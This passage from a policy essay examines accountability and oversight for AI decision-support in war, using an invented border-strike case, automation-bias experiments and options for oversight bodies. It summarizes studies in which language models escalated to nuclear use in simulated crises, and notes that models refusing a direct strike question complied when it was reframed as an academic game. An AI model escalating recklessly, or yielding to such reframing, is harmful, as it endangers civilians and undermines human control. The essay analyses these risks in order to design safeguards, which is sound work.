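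A minister who avoided written advice for that reason would gain little, because someone who refuses to open a report could still reasonably have found out what was in it.

### Why command responsibility does not settle the matter

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military law can already hold a commander criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if the commander failed to prevent or punish them. Gray (2022) examines this doctrine in Australian law after the Brereton inquiry into killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. The prosecution must prove that the accused commanded the people who committed the crime, along with a mental element that differs between legal systems. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers military commanders who knew of the crimes or "should have known" of them. Australia's criminal code requires knowledge or recklessness,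 which is harder to prove.

Software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't provide the proxy responsibility it seems to offer. A commander may have to answer for a pilot who deliberately bombs a village, but if a false alarm leads honest people to bomb an exercise, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of humans and expects the weapons to be more accurate. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the accountability gap arises because prosecutors would struggle to attribute war crimes to people who had little or no control over the weapon. A lower error rate would be welcome, but it would not help prosecutors with the errors that remained.

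The "should have known" standard is still worth borrowing for duties outside criminal law because it requires commanders to look for signs of trouble instead of waiting for a report. A minister who relies on a forecasting system could have a similar duty to ask about its known errors, with dismissal instead of prison as the penalty.

### Whether leaders are simply responsible anyway

Some philosophers think that the gap is an illusion. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that AI is not an agent, so the human who uses it never really loses control. Even if a commander cannot predict what an autonomous weapon will do, nothing would have happened if the commander had not switched it on. That was the last relevant human choice, and the commander can be blamed for it. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues, on different grounds, that forces can deploy weapons that select their own targets and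 still keep clear lines of responsibility, if they set limits in advance on how the weapons may operate and what they may be used against.

The argument is stronger for decision support than for weapons. The last relevant choice before the border strike was the minister's order, given after the machine had finished. "The minister" is the correct answer to parliament's question about who must explain the strike.

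The fact that the minister gave the order is a less convincing basis for blame. It shows that the minister could have stopped the strike, but not that they had the information that should have led them to stop it. Parliament also learns nothing from it about the people who set the threshold, wrote "almost certain" or cut a sentence from the brief.

Leaders can also remain responsible without feeling that they are. Erskine calls this the risk of "misplaced responsibility". People who see an AI system as a kind of colleague may treat it as able to share responsibility, and leaders may believe that they are free of moral blame. Erskine considers them mistaken, but a minister who thinks the machine shares the blame may still order a strike that they would have refused to order if they felt solely responsible.

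Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost when officials work with AI whose moral status is in dispute. They attribute these sinks to how people design a bureaucracy's structure, and deny that AI makes them inevitable. If they are right, leaders can be responsible in principle while their organisation makes it almost impossible to hold them to account. The remedy would be to redesign the organisation, as Sienknecht proposes.

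### Too many responsible people

A critic could object that the problem is the opposite of the one Sienknecht describes, because after the strike parliament could blame many people: the developer, the integrators, the analyst, the staff officer, the lawyers and three ministers. *Uncovering the gap* would support this objection with its emphasis on many hands. *The Accountability Horizon* cites evidence that ordinary people spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI, which might also support it.

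The critic is probably right that there are usually plenty of people who did something wrong. But when many people contribute to a decision, there may be nobody with a clear duty to explain, apologise or put things right. Each can honestly describe a small error and assume that somebody else had checked the rest. An oversight body would make this worse if it only added eight more people to those involved.

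The useful reform would be to give each duty to one person. Several people could still share the blame for a failure, because one may have neglected a duty and another encouraged the neglect. But everyone would know before a crisis who had to check the threshold.

Other states also need to know who answers for the decision. Deeks suggests in her brief for Erskine that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, and concludes that states should hesitate to use machines that are no more accurate than people. Her point may also be a reason for leaders to take responsibility in public, since a neighbouring state deciding whether to retaliate could accept a prime minister's apology more easily than a technical report on a fault.

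### Whether a declaration can create responsibility

NATO's principles for the use of AI in defence include the sentence "clear human responsibility shall apply", which The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, sets beside American and British wording about human judgement and oversight. Adopting this principle does not ensure that anyone will deserve the blame when a system fails. A philosopher could make the same objection to proxy responsibility, because signing a form does not make a minister blameworthy for the false alarm if nobody was to blame for it.

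The objection holds for blame but not for duties, which people often create by agreement. A lifeguard who takes the job accepts a duty to watch the beach, and deserves blame for sleeping through an emergency but not for a death that no lifeguard could have prevented. Proxy responsibility should therefore begin as a duty that a person accepts in advance, and lead to blame only if that person neglects it.

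A person can also answer for something without being at fault. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window pays for it and thinks it right to apologise. The philosopher Trystan Goetze proposes a similar vicarious responsibility for AI, which comes from being morally entangled with what the system does. In the border case, this could support compensation for the villagers' families even if every official had been careful.

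A duty means little if the person who holds it cannot carry it out. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* uses the term "oversight theatre" for people following the procedure without actually overseeing the system, and argues that this does not meet their obligation. If nobody can make a system possible to oversee, the obligation is to defer using it. If a defence ministry finds no official willing to accept the duty of checking the alarm, it should treat that as a warning about the system rather than look for someone more junior to accept it.

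### Scapegoats and shields

An oversight body could take blame that belongs to others. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes this danger for users of AI agents in general. It argues that effective oversight requires knowing what a system can do, observing what it is doing, controlling its behaviour and intervening in time when it fails. Users often have to act as the safety mechanism without enough authority or resources. They risk becoming "liability sponges" or "moral crumple zones", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

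Members of an advisory body could easily be blamed for a strike they had no power to stop, because their names would be on the review of the warning. The analyst is at similar risk, because a phrase like "almost certain" is easy to quote in a headline.

The opposite danger is that the body protects people who should answer for a decision. Guidance documents can pass responsibility down a hierarchy, section by section. Hirblinger, Hoffmann and Lidén (2025), in *Decentred dereliction in digital international relations*, study how ethical guidance on PeaceTech, digital technology for peacebuilding, constructs moral responsibility, which they describe as "cascading". A defence ministry could produce the same effect by telling users to follow the integrators' instructions, integrators to follow the supplier's terms, and the supplier to comply with the ministry's guidelines.

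In DKI APCSS's chapter on machine-age warfare, Filler gives the moral reason for resisting this. He draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that leaders may have to use violence to prevent a greater evil but can't escape responsibility for the wrong that remains. Filler wants that burden to stay with the people who decide when and how to use force. He adds that refusing to use AI may also be culpable if AI could reasonably have reduced civilian harm or protected friendly forces. Somebody in the institution must therefore answer for the choice to use the border system or not, and having kept AI out isn't automatically a defence.

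A few rules would reduce both dangers. The body should never approve a strike, only report what it found and what it could not check. Its members should answer only for that report. The minister should then explain in writing why the evidence is good enough, without citing the body's existence as a reason. A determined minister could still blame the experts, but parliament would be able to compare the minister's explanation with the body's report.

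### Duties for the border warning

The following example allocation for the invented government gives each duty to one named person, with a deputy for when that person is asleep or abroad.

| Person | Duty | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Approve the system's use for warnings. Ask what supports the deadline. Give written reasons for any strike | Ordering the strike, and failing to ask |
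| Supplier's chief engineer | Disclose test results, known faults and every update | False, missing or late information about the model |
| Head of integration | Set the threshold and display. Record the case for any alternative left out | Showing one forecast only, unless a named superior insisted on it |
| Duty analyst | Label the AI's contribution. Keep the meaning of its figures | Turning "95%" into "almost certain" |
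| Chief of staff | Pass on every serious caveat | Any caveat that the staff removes |
| Legal adviser | Apply the law to the evidence and its doubts, not to the headline | Advice that ignores a doubt in the record |
| Lead reviewer, oversight body | Report in writing, by an agreed hour, what the system cannot know and what nobody has verified | An omission that a competent reviewer would have caught. Not the strike |

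Each person would accept the duty in writing before the system enters service. They could refuse if they lacked the access, authority or time to perform it. The minister would then have to provide what was missing, give the duty to someone who could perform it, or leave the system switched off.

The minister's statement when ordering the strike could be short: "I have read the oversight body's report. I know that only the AI forecast supports the 72-hour deadline. I am ordering the strike because ..." A minister who can't complete that last sentence with a reason should not give the order.

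If the lead reviewer reported on time that nobody had verified the social-media posts, and the minister went ahead with the strike anyway, the minister would answer for it politically and, unless there were strong reasons for haste, morally. The analyst would still answer for the words "almost certain", but the minister could no longer use those words as an excuse.

Suppose instead that the agreed hour had not yet come, and that the staff had cut the sentence about missing diplomatic reporting at 07:50. The chief of staff would answer for the cut, even if a junior officer had made it, and the officer would have to explain why. The minister would share the blame only if a reasonable question would have revealed the missing sentence, or if there had been time to wait for the report.

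In the hardest case, everyone did their duty, but the neighbour's own intelligence service had faked posts and staged troop movements so convincingly that no reasonable check would have exposed them. Perhaps nobody in the government would then deserve blame for believing the alarm. The minister would still have to explain the order to parliament and arrange compensation for the villagers' families, and might decide to resign, as Carrington did.

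## Monitoring the systems and the skill of the people who use them

In the border case, the head of integration is responsible for the alarm threshold, and the duty analyst for preserving the meaning of the system's figures. Both jobs depend on the system working as well as it did in its tests and on the analyst still being able to tell a good warning from a bad one. Either can change unnoticed, for example when the supplier updates the model, the neighbour moves its exercises to a new area, or the analyst spends three years accepting the system's output. An oversight body would therefore have to monitor the software, the people, and how well the two work together.

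### Testing before use

Engineers prefer to test a product in conditions close to real use. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, doubt that armed forces can always do this with AI, because they may learn how a system behaves in a real crisis only after leaders have acted. Assaad and Williams also stress emergent behaviour, which comes from interactions between the parts of a system, so testers may not see it in any single part.

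To explore the problem, they imagine a decision-support system with three sets of models. The first looks for departures from peacetime activity in sensor data. The second picks out unusual items in intelligence and media reports. The third uses the resulting threat analysis to suggest strategies, although it was trained partly on data collected and labelled for civilian purposes. Each set might pass its own test, but a false reading in the sensor data could still lead the system to recommend a strike. An oversight body should therefore ask for a test of the whole chain, including the person who reads the display.

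Testers can run the system on past crises, but if it contains a language model, its training text may already describe how those crises ended. Predicting Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is not evidence of skill if the model was trained on news reports of the invasion. Testers could use only crises that began after the training data ends, but there may be very few. They could also invent crises, but they would then have to decide what preparations for an attack look like, and a high score may only mean that the developers made the same assumptions as the testers.

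In separate briefs for Erskine, Deeks and Logan suggest sharing some of this work. Deeks proposes that Australia and its closest intelligence allies test how their systems interact, both as partners and as opponents. Logan suggests a testing ground to inform what agencies buy and how they use it. In a third brief, Benjamin Zala of Monash University recommends that governments limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for. In the border case, the government might let an alarm trigger a call to the embassy or the dispersal of aircraft, but not a strike. That seems a sensible default, since no test can establish how the system would perform in a real crisis.

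### Updates, drift and incidents

Once the border system is in service, its false alarms are fairly easy to count. A year contains about 122 periods of 72 hours, so if the system wrongly flags 2% of quiet periods, it should raise two or three false alarms a year. If the rate climbs to 5%, it should raise about six. If the rate were still 2%, the chance of six or more false alarms in a year would be only about 4%, so six would be a good reason to retest the system.

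Missed attacks are much harder to monitor. If an attack comes in 1 period out of 1,000, the country faces one about every eight years. The system's detection rate could fall from 95% to 50% without anyone noticing in daily use. The oversight body would have to keep running test cases, including some in which the neighbour prepares an attack in a new way.

Even false alarms can be hard to identify. If the government mobilises after an alarm and no attack follows, the mobilisation may have deterred one, so reviewers should record the alarm as unresolved. Counting such alarms as false could make the system look worse than it is, and counting them as successes would mean that no alarm that led to mobilisation could ever be judged wrong.

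After an update, testers should compare the two versions case by case as well as on average. Suppose both versions get 90 out of 100 test cases right, but the old one made its mistakes in bad weather and the new one makes them during military exercises. Analysts who had learned to distrust the system in bad weather would now be suspicious at the wrong times. In her brief for Erskine, Vold recommends continual monitoring for a related reason. A tool can become part of how its user thinks, so a change or breakdown in the tool also affects the user's own abilities.

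Incident reports capture problems that tests miss. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three friendly airmen. Failures in the automated tracking and identification systems contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, the crew made the error even though the computer was right. A report should therefore record what the system did, what the people did, and why they believed or disbelieved the system.

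Near misses matter most, because they are more common than fatal errors and nobody has died. But an analyst who almost passed on a false warning has little reason to report it. American pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An oversight body could run a similar scheme, which would protect an analyst who admits an honest mistake but not a chief of staff who deliberately removes a caveat.

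### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested how language models behave in invented crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, and their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

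In 95% of the games, at least one side escalated at least as far as using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, a side at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind aimed at an enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war.

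GPT-5.2 also played very differently when the game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games, including those against itself, and in every game with a deadline. Payne concludes that evaluators should test models under different time limits, though he accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Still, the 72-hour warning in the border case is a deadline, so testers should run that case with and without it.

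The 95% figure may overstate how often a side actually used nuclear weapons, because Payne counts every move at or above the level of tactical use, and some of the higher moves are threats. His rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that escalated further on each turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that made concessions would usually have lost territory, which may partly explain why none did.

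*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports much less dramatic results from a simpler test. Researchers from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied which real state was making the decision and asked each resulting question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

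GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. Part of it comes from the number of choices. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices. If each choice independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of seeing it at least once in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The rest of the gap probably reflects Payne's rules, his way of counting and the pressure that built up during a game. An official who quoted either study's figure as the model's tendency to use nuclear weapons would mislead the minister.

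Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for an oversight body is how often the models gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a strike in 10% of runs, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing this, and one who asks five times still has a 59% chance. The tester would have to ask 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the recommendation at least once. But a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

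The models' answers also depended heavily on which country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different doctrines. In the border case, testers could swap the two countries' names and ask an expert whether any change in the advice made strategic sense.

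The language of a prompt can affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game between two fictional countries, one with nuclear weapons and one without, and varies only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models also refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine tested models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal during testing is therefore weak reassurance if the integrators may later word the prompts differently.

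Simulated play cannot show what a minister would do with a model's advice. The models in these studies had no intelligence staff to question them and did not answer to voters. Jensen and colleagues did not put their scenarios to human experts, so their results do not show whether people would have been more cautious. Developers have since released successors to all three models that Payne tested. Jensen and colleagues say that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic model. They recommend testing each system separately, which for the border system means testing the version the analyst uses.

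### How far people follow the machine

Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries whether they trusted AI and observed how they responded to its advice. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

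Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in what it can do. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested raised the rate of switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, so a sticker reading "tested" would probably change little in the border office.

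Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the adviser was sometimes right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) extended the analysis by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. They changed 14% of their answers after receiving advice, and the public changed 23%. The paper's text gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar. On those lower rates, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing (8.5%) as when it had not (4.6%), while the public switched about equally often in both cases.

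Kahn and colleagues also looked at mistakes, but only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of these trials, and the researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. They think the cadets' training may explain the difference.

The cadets may instead have switched less because they were better at recognising aircraft, regardless of what they had learned about AI. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it.

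The cadets followed advice much less often than the public, yet the two groups reported similar trust, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. A questionnaire alone would have missed most of the difference in behaviour. This is a reason for caution about Paul Lushenko's conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which measured only attitudes. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features of an imaginary system at once to see which ones change people's opinions.

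In his brief for Erskine, Lushenko reports that officers generally trusted AI. Factors that shaped their trust included non-lethal use, precision, human oversight, protection of civilians and soldiers, and regulation, especially international regulation. The brief gives no sample size or effect sizes. His officers are more like the people in a real war room than cadets or members of the public are, but the results concern which systems they would accept, and a person can trust a system for good reasons and still miss its mistakes.

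None of these experiments tested leaders deciding whether to go to war. They may also understate automation bias, because participants in the aircraft task had to commit to an answer before they received advice. In the border office, the machine selects the images analysts see and shows them its forecast before they make their own judgment.

### When 90% agreement is a bad result

An oversight body can measure performance directly by giving staff test recommendations for which it knows the right answers. Suppose it gives the border staff 200 recommendations, each classifying some activity as either an exercise or preparation for an attack. With only two options, staff who reject a wrong classification arrive at the right one. The system is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40. The staff accept 150 of the right recommendations and 30 of the wrong ones.

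The staff agreed with the system in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. The system made 40 errors, and the staff accepted 30 of them, or 75%. They caught the other 10 but wrongly rejected 10 good recommendations, so the final answers were right in 160 cases, the same number as the system would have got right without them. A manager might still take the high agreement rate as a sign that the system is good and the staff are comfortable with it.

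| How the staff behave | Right ones accepted (of 160) | Wrong ones accepted (of 40) | Agreement | Errors that pass | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 150 | 30 | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Accept everything | 160 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| More suspicious | 130 | 10 | 70% | 25% | 80% |
| Better at spotting errors | 160 | 20 | 90% | 50% | 90% |

The last group agrees with the system exactly as often as the first but gets 20 more cases right. The oversight body therefore cannot judge from the agreement rate whether the human check works. It needs to know how many correct and how many incorrect recommendations the staff accepted.

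The suspicious group accepted only a quarter of the wrong recommendations, but it also rejected 30 good ones, so its total score is no better. It may still be the better group for some jobs. Its mistakes are less harmful if accepting a false warning could start a war and rejecting a true one would lose a few hours of preparation, but they might not be if the neighbour could attack without further notice. The minister should decide which mistakes matter more before anyone trains the staff to be more sceptical.

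Forty errors are also a small sample. With 30 of 40 getting past the staff, the long-run rate at which they miss errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, so an improvement from 75% to 65% in next year's test might be luck. The test may make people unusually alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Staff who see a mistake in every fifth case may watch more carefully than staff who see one a month. The test should also include cases in which the system wrongly raises no alarm, because analysts who wait for one can miss an attack.

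A body could get more realistic results by slipping test cases into ordinary work, but this is dangerous in a warning system. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live computers of the North American air-defence command and looked like a Soviet missile attack. The border staff should take such tests on a separate copy of the system, or at least on one with no connection to the minister's office.

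### Losing skills and keeping the ones that matter

People who seldom do a task without help may become worse at it, and there is some evidence of this from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28% of the time before AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed, but the decline appeared within months.

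Armed forces could also lose skills by cutting the jobs in which people learn them. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using the American Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. Such a reduction leaves far fewer junior officers who know how to do the work when the system fails.

Osonde Osoba, who studies AI and decision-making, takes a more favourable view of such changes. In his brief for Erskine, he calls deskilling the flip side of beneficial specialisation. If people and machines each do what they are good at, the team may decide better even though its human members can do less alone. That loss is acceptable for many skills, such as measuring satellite photographs with a ruler.

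But specialisation is safest when somebody else can check the specialist's work. If the border analysts can no longer recognise an exercise, nobody in the office can tell when the system mistakes one for an attack. The staff should keep the skills they need to notice the system's errors, work without it if a supplier withdraws it, and teach newcomers. They can let other skills lapse. The 200-case test helps them decide which skills to keep, because it shows which kinds of error people have stopped noticing.

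One remedy is Jenny Davis's proposal for "experts in the loop", which would include senior officers and intelligence specialists among the core decision-makers wherever AI contributes to high-stakes decisions. She thinks people with mainly technical skills are inadequate for this role. Her experts would learn the basics of AI, keep training in their own fields and be assessed regularly. The cadets' practice scores give her some support, since knowing aircraft may have helped them more than knowing about AI. Regular assessment is essential because a general who was an expert ten years ago may have relied on software ever since.

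Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo puts more weight on training analysts and on a "challenge function", a part of the organisation whose job is to question AI-assisted analysis. He wants officials to practise this routinely before a crisis. His training would include "futures literacy", the ability to think through several possible futures, which would be useful when a screen shows only one. However, a challenge team can become like the suspicious group in the table, and if it objects to everything, busy people will stop listening. The oversight body should therefore record how many of the team's objections later proved correct.

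Practicing without AI is the most direct way to protect the underlying skill. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation. The border analysts could work from the raw images one day a week. On other days, they could write down their own estimates for a sample of cases before seeing the system's. This takes time but gives the oversight body a continuous record of how well the analysts perform without the system.

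Red teams (groups that attack their own side's systems and plans) can show whether all this works under pressure. Osoba recommends regular exercises to look for blind spots that AI creates in an institution. In the border case, a red team might flood a test copy's social-media feed with false posts and see whether anyone asks for a second source. Neil Renic writes in his brief that virtual reality could help researchers find the speed at which people lose the ability to reason about a decision and override the machine. These exercises don't build the skill needed to fix the weaknesses they find.

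If a ministry could afford only one change, the best choice would probably be to record analysts' estimates before they see the system's. This costs little, exercises the skill that analysts might lose, and restores the independent judgement assumed in the aircraft experiments. The red team should come next, since people who do well on a quiet day may do badly during an early-morning alarm.

### How the overseers keep their own expertise

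Members of the oversight body would face the same problems as the people they monitor, and in some ways worse ones. They would see few real decisions about war, so they would get little practice. Members who came from industry would soon have outdated knowledge. Members might also use AI to search the huge logs they receive, and come to overlook whatever it leaves out.

The members should therefore run some of the tests themselves instead of only reading the supplier's results. Asking a model the same question 29 times is tedious, but a member who has seen its answers change will read the next confident report more skeptically. Members should also take a 200-case test like the one the analysts take, but with different cases, and search a sample of the logs by hand.

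They could score themselves by estimating the chance that each test recommendation is wrong. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the member's estimate, and o is 1 if the recommendation was wrong and 0 if it was right. Lower scores are better. A member who knows only that a fifth of the recommendations are wrong, and answers 20% every time, would score:

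0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

A member who regularly fails to beat 0.16 adds no information beyond the system's known error rate. That member may still be an excellent lawyer, and the body needs lawyers, but someone else should judge whether the warning is sound.

Outsiders should set and mark this test, because a body that examined itself would be tempted to choose easy cases. They should also compare the body's past reports with what happened later. This comparison should include doubts that turned out to be unfounded, because a reviewer who objects to every warning will eventually be right about one, and anyone who looked only at that case would mistake luck for expertise.

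## Where the body sits, what powers it has and how fast it can act

Suppose that at nine in the morning the lead reviewer in the border case finds that the alarm depends on unverified social-media posts. Rules set long before the crisis determine whether the reviewer can see the minister or only send a report, and whether the minister has to answer the report. If the reviewer works for the general who wants the strike, sending the report could end the reviewer's career.

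### Inside or outside the armed forces

Sienknecht would put the body inside the military, as a department alongside the others. Its staff would then learn about a new system while the integrators are still choosing its settings. In a crisis, they would already be on site with the right clearances, whereas an outside body might spend the first day of a 72-hour warning asking for documents.

But insiders depend on their colleagues for promotion and tend to share their assumptions. The military is also only one of the institutions involved. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence-policy magazine, intelligence agencies use AI to collect, sort and analyse data for military operations, so rules that cover only operational use would miss critical points. A body in the defence staff would see the border warning only after an intelligence agency had filtered the images and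 intercepts behind it.

One compromise is to put the oversight body inside the defence ministry but outside the units it oversees, as Britain did with its Military Aviation Authority. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had treated the aircraft's safety assessment as paperwork because they assumed that a Nimrod was safe anyway. The ministry created the authority in 2010. It is separate from the units that fly military aircraft, and it can suspend the approvals that organisations need to design or maintain them.

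Assaad and Williams would let the experts who review a decision-support system conclude that a state should not use it at all. The independent regulator they suggest would check these reviews and whether the organisation had applied the experts' safeguards. It could borrow from the way states control nuclear technology. Nuclear regulators have real power over operators because they can refuse a licence. Their job is also easier in one respect, because engineers can test a reactor's pumps far more thoroughly than anyone can test a forecast of war.

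A government could combine these models by placing reviewers inside the ministry and the agencies but having an outside office hire, pay and promote them. The reviewers would have insiders' access, and the general in the border case would have no say over their careers.

### Advice, a duty to reply, delay or a veto

Sienknecht proposes a body that only advises. In her brief for Erskine, she also calls for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would leave fewer cases with no human to advise. Advice takes little time and leaves the decision with people voters can remove. Officials may also speak more openly to an adviser than to someone who can stop them.

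Advice is easy to ignore, however. In 2022 Axon, the company that makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. The Pentagon did take advice from its Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. But in April 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the members of that board and of the department's other advisory boards.

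Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues that overseers are independent only if they can make decisions. Its model is Meta's Oversight Board, which can order the company to restore a deleted Facebook post. The argument is stronger for companies than for governments, because nobody elected Meta's managers and Meta can delete a wrongly restored post again. A body that wrongly stopped a country from defending itself might be unable to correct the mistake.

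A duty to reply would require the minister to answer the body's report in the written reasons for a strike. This would give the body's advice some force while leaving the decision with the minister. The risk is that the minister would reply with a standard paragraph that fits every report. The body could make this harder by numbering its doubts and requiring an answer to each. In the border case, an answer beginning "we accept the risk that the posts are false because ..." would take the minister a few minutes to write and would be hard to copy from an earlier crisis.

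A power to delay is harder to judge because its value depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. Suppose reviewers could hold a strike for six hours, and that this would expose half of all false alarms but make the government respond too late to 5% of real attacks. With the improved border system, about 84 of every 100 alarms in a crisis would be correct and 16 false. The delay would then prevent eight mistaken strikes and cause about four late responses. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much damage a late response would do.

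In quiet times, only about 4.5 of every 100 alarms would be correct. The same delay would prevent about 48 mistaken strikes per 100 alarms and cause fewer than one late response per 400 alarms. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a legislature should allow a longer delay when relations were calm before the alarm and a very short one in a crisis. Once the neighbour's forces have crossed the border, there is no forecast to check, so there is no reason for a delay.

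A veto would be the best protection against a reckless minister, but it would also let unelected experts overrule a government on its most serious duty. They would probably use it too cautiously or hardly ever. The case for a veto is much stronger when the decision is whether to use a system rather than whether to go to war. The body could refuse to let the border system into service, or withdraw it after a bad update, and the government could still defend the country with its older methods.

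The best combination is probably binding power over systems and records, a duty to reply on individual recommendations, and a short delay for a first strike that relies mainly on a forecast. The minister could end the delay early, but only by giving parliament written reasons.

### What existing institutions can do

The Dutch have given outsiders a veto over some intelligence work. Since 2018 a three-member commission has checked ministers' permission for the civilian and military intelligence services to use their most intrusive powers. At least two of its members must be experienced judges. Any permission the commission finds unlawful lapses. In an emergency the service can start at once, but must stop if the commission later objects. In its early years the commission rejected only a few per cent of permissions, which may mean that the services prepared their requests carefully or that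 the commission was lenient.

The Dutch intelligence services complained that prior review was too slow for following foreign hackers, who often switch servers. A temporary law of July 2024 therefore moved some checks to a second body, which supervises operations while they are under way and can order them to stop. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the first commission's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. The Dutch system is the closest test of whether binding review can work quickly, though it covers hacking and interception rather than war.

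Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security examines whether intelligence agencies acted lawfully and properly. The inspector-general has a staff of a few dozen and unusually wide access, with powers to enter the agencies' premises, demand documents and question people under oath. The inspector-general has no veto, can only recommend changes, and does not review the cabinet's decision to use force. The office has traditionally covered six agencies, two of them in the defence department. In 2025 the government introduced legislation to extend this to all ten agencies in the national intelligence community.

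The Pentagon's inspector general has a far larger staff and audits almost anything the department does. In 2022 the office published an evaluation of how officials monitored the contracts for Project Maven, the department's early AI project. The defence secretary can block an investigation that touches sensitive operations, but must then explain the decision to Congress. The office is also slow. It took almost nine months to report on the March 2025 Signal discussion of strikes in Yemen, and Hegseth gave it a written statement instead of an interview.

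The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation examines whether major systems work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, and the largest programmes cannot go into full production until it has reported. The Pentagon did not approve the F-35 fighter for full production until March 2024, partly because the simulator for its final tests was late. The office could test a decision-support system with real operators, but its strongest powers cover large purchases of equipment, and software that changes every few weeks has no clear equivalent of the move to full production.

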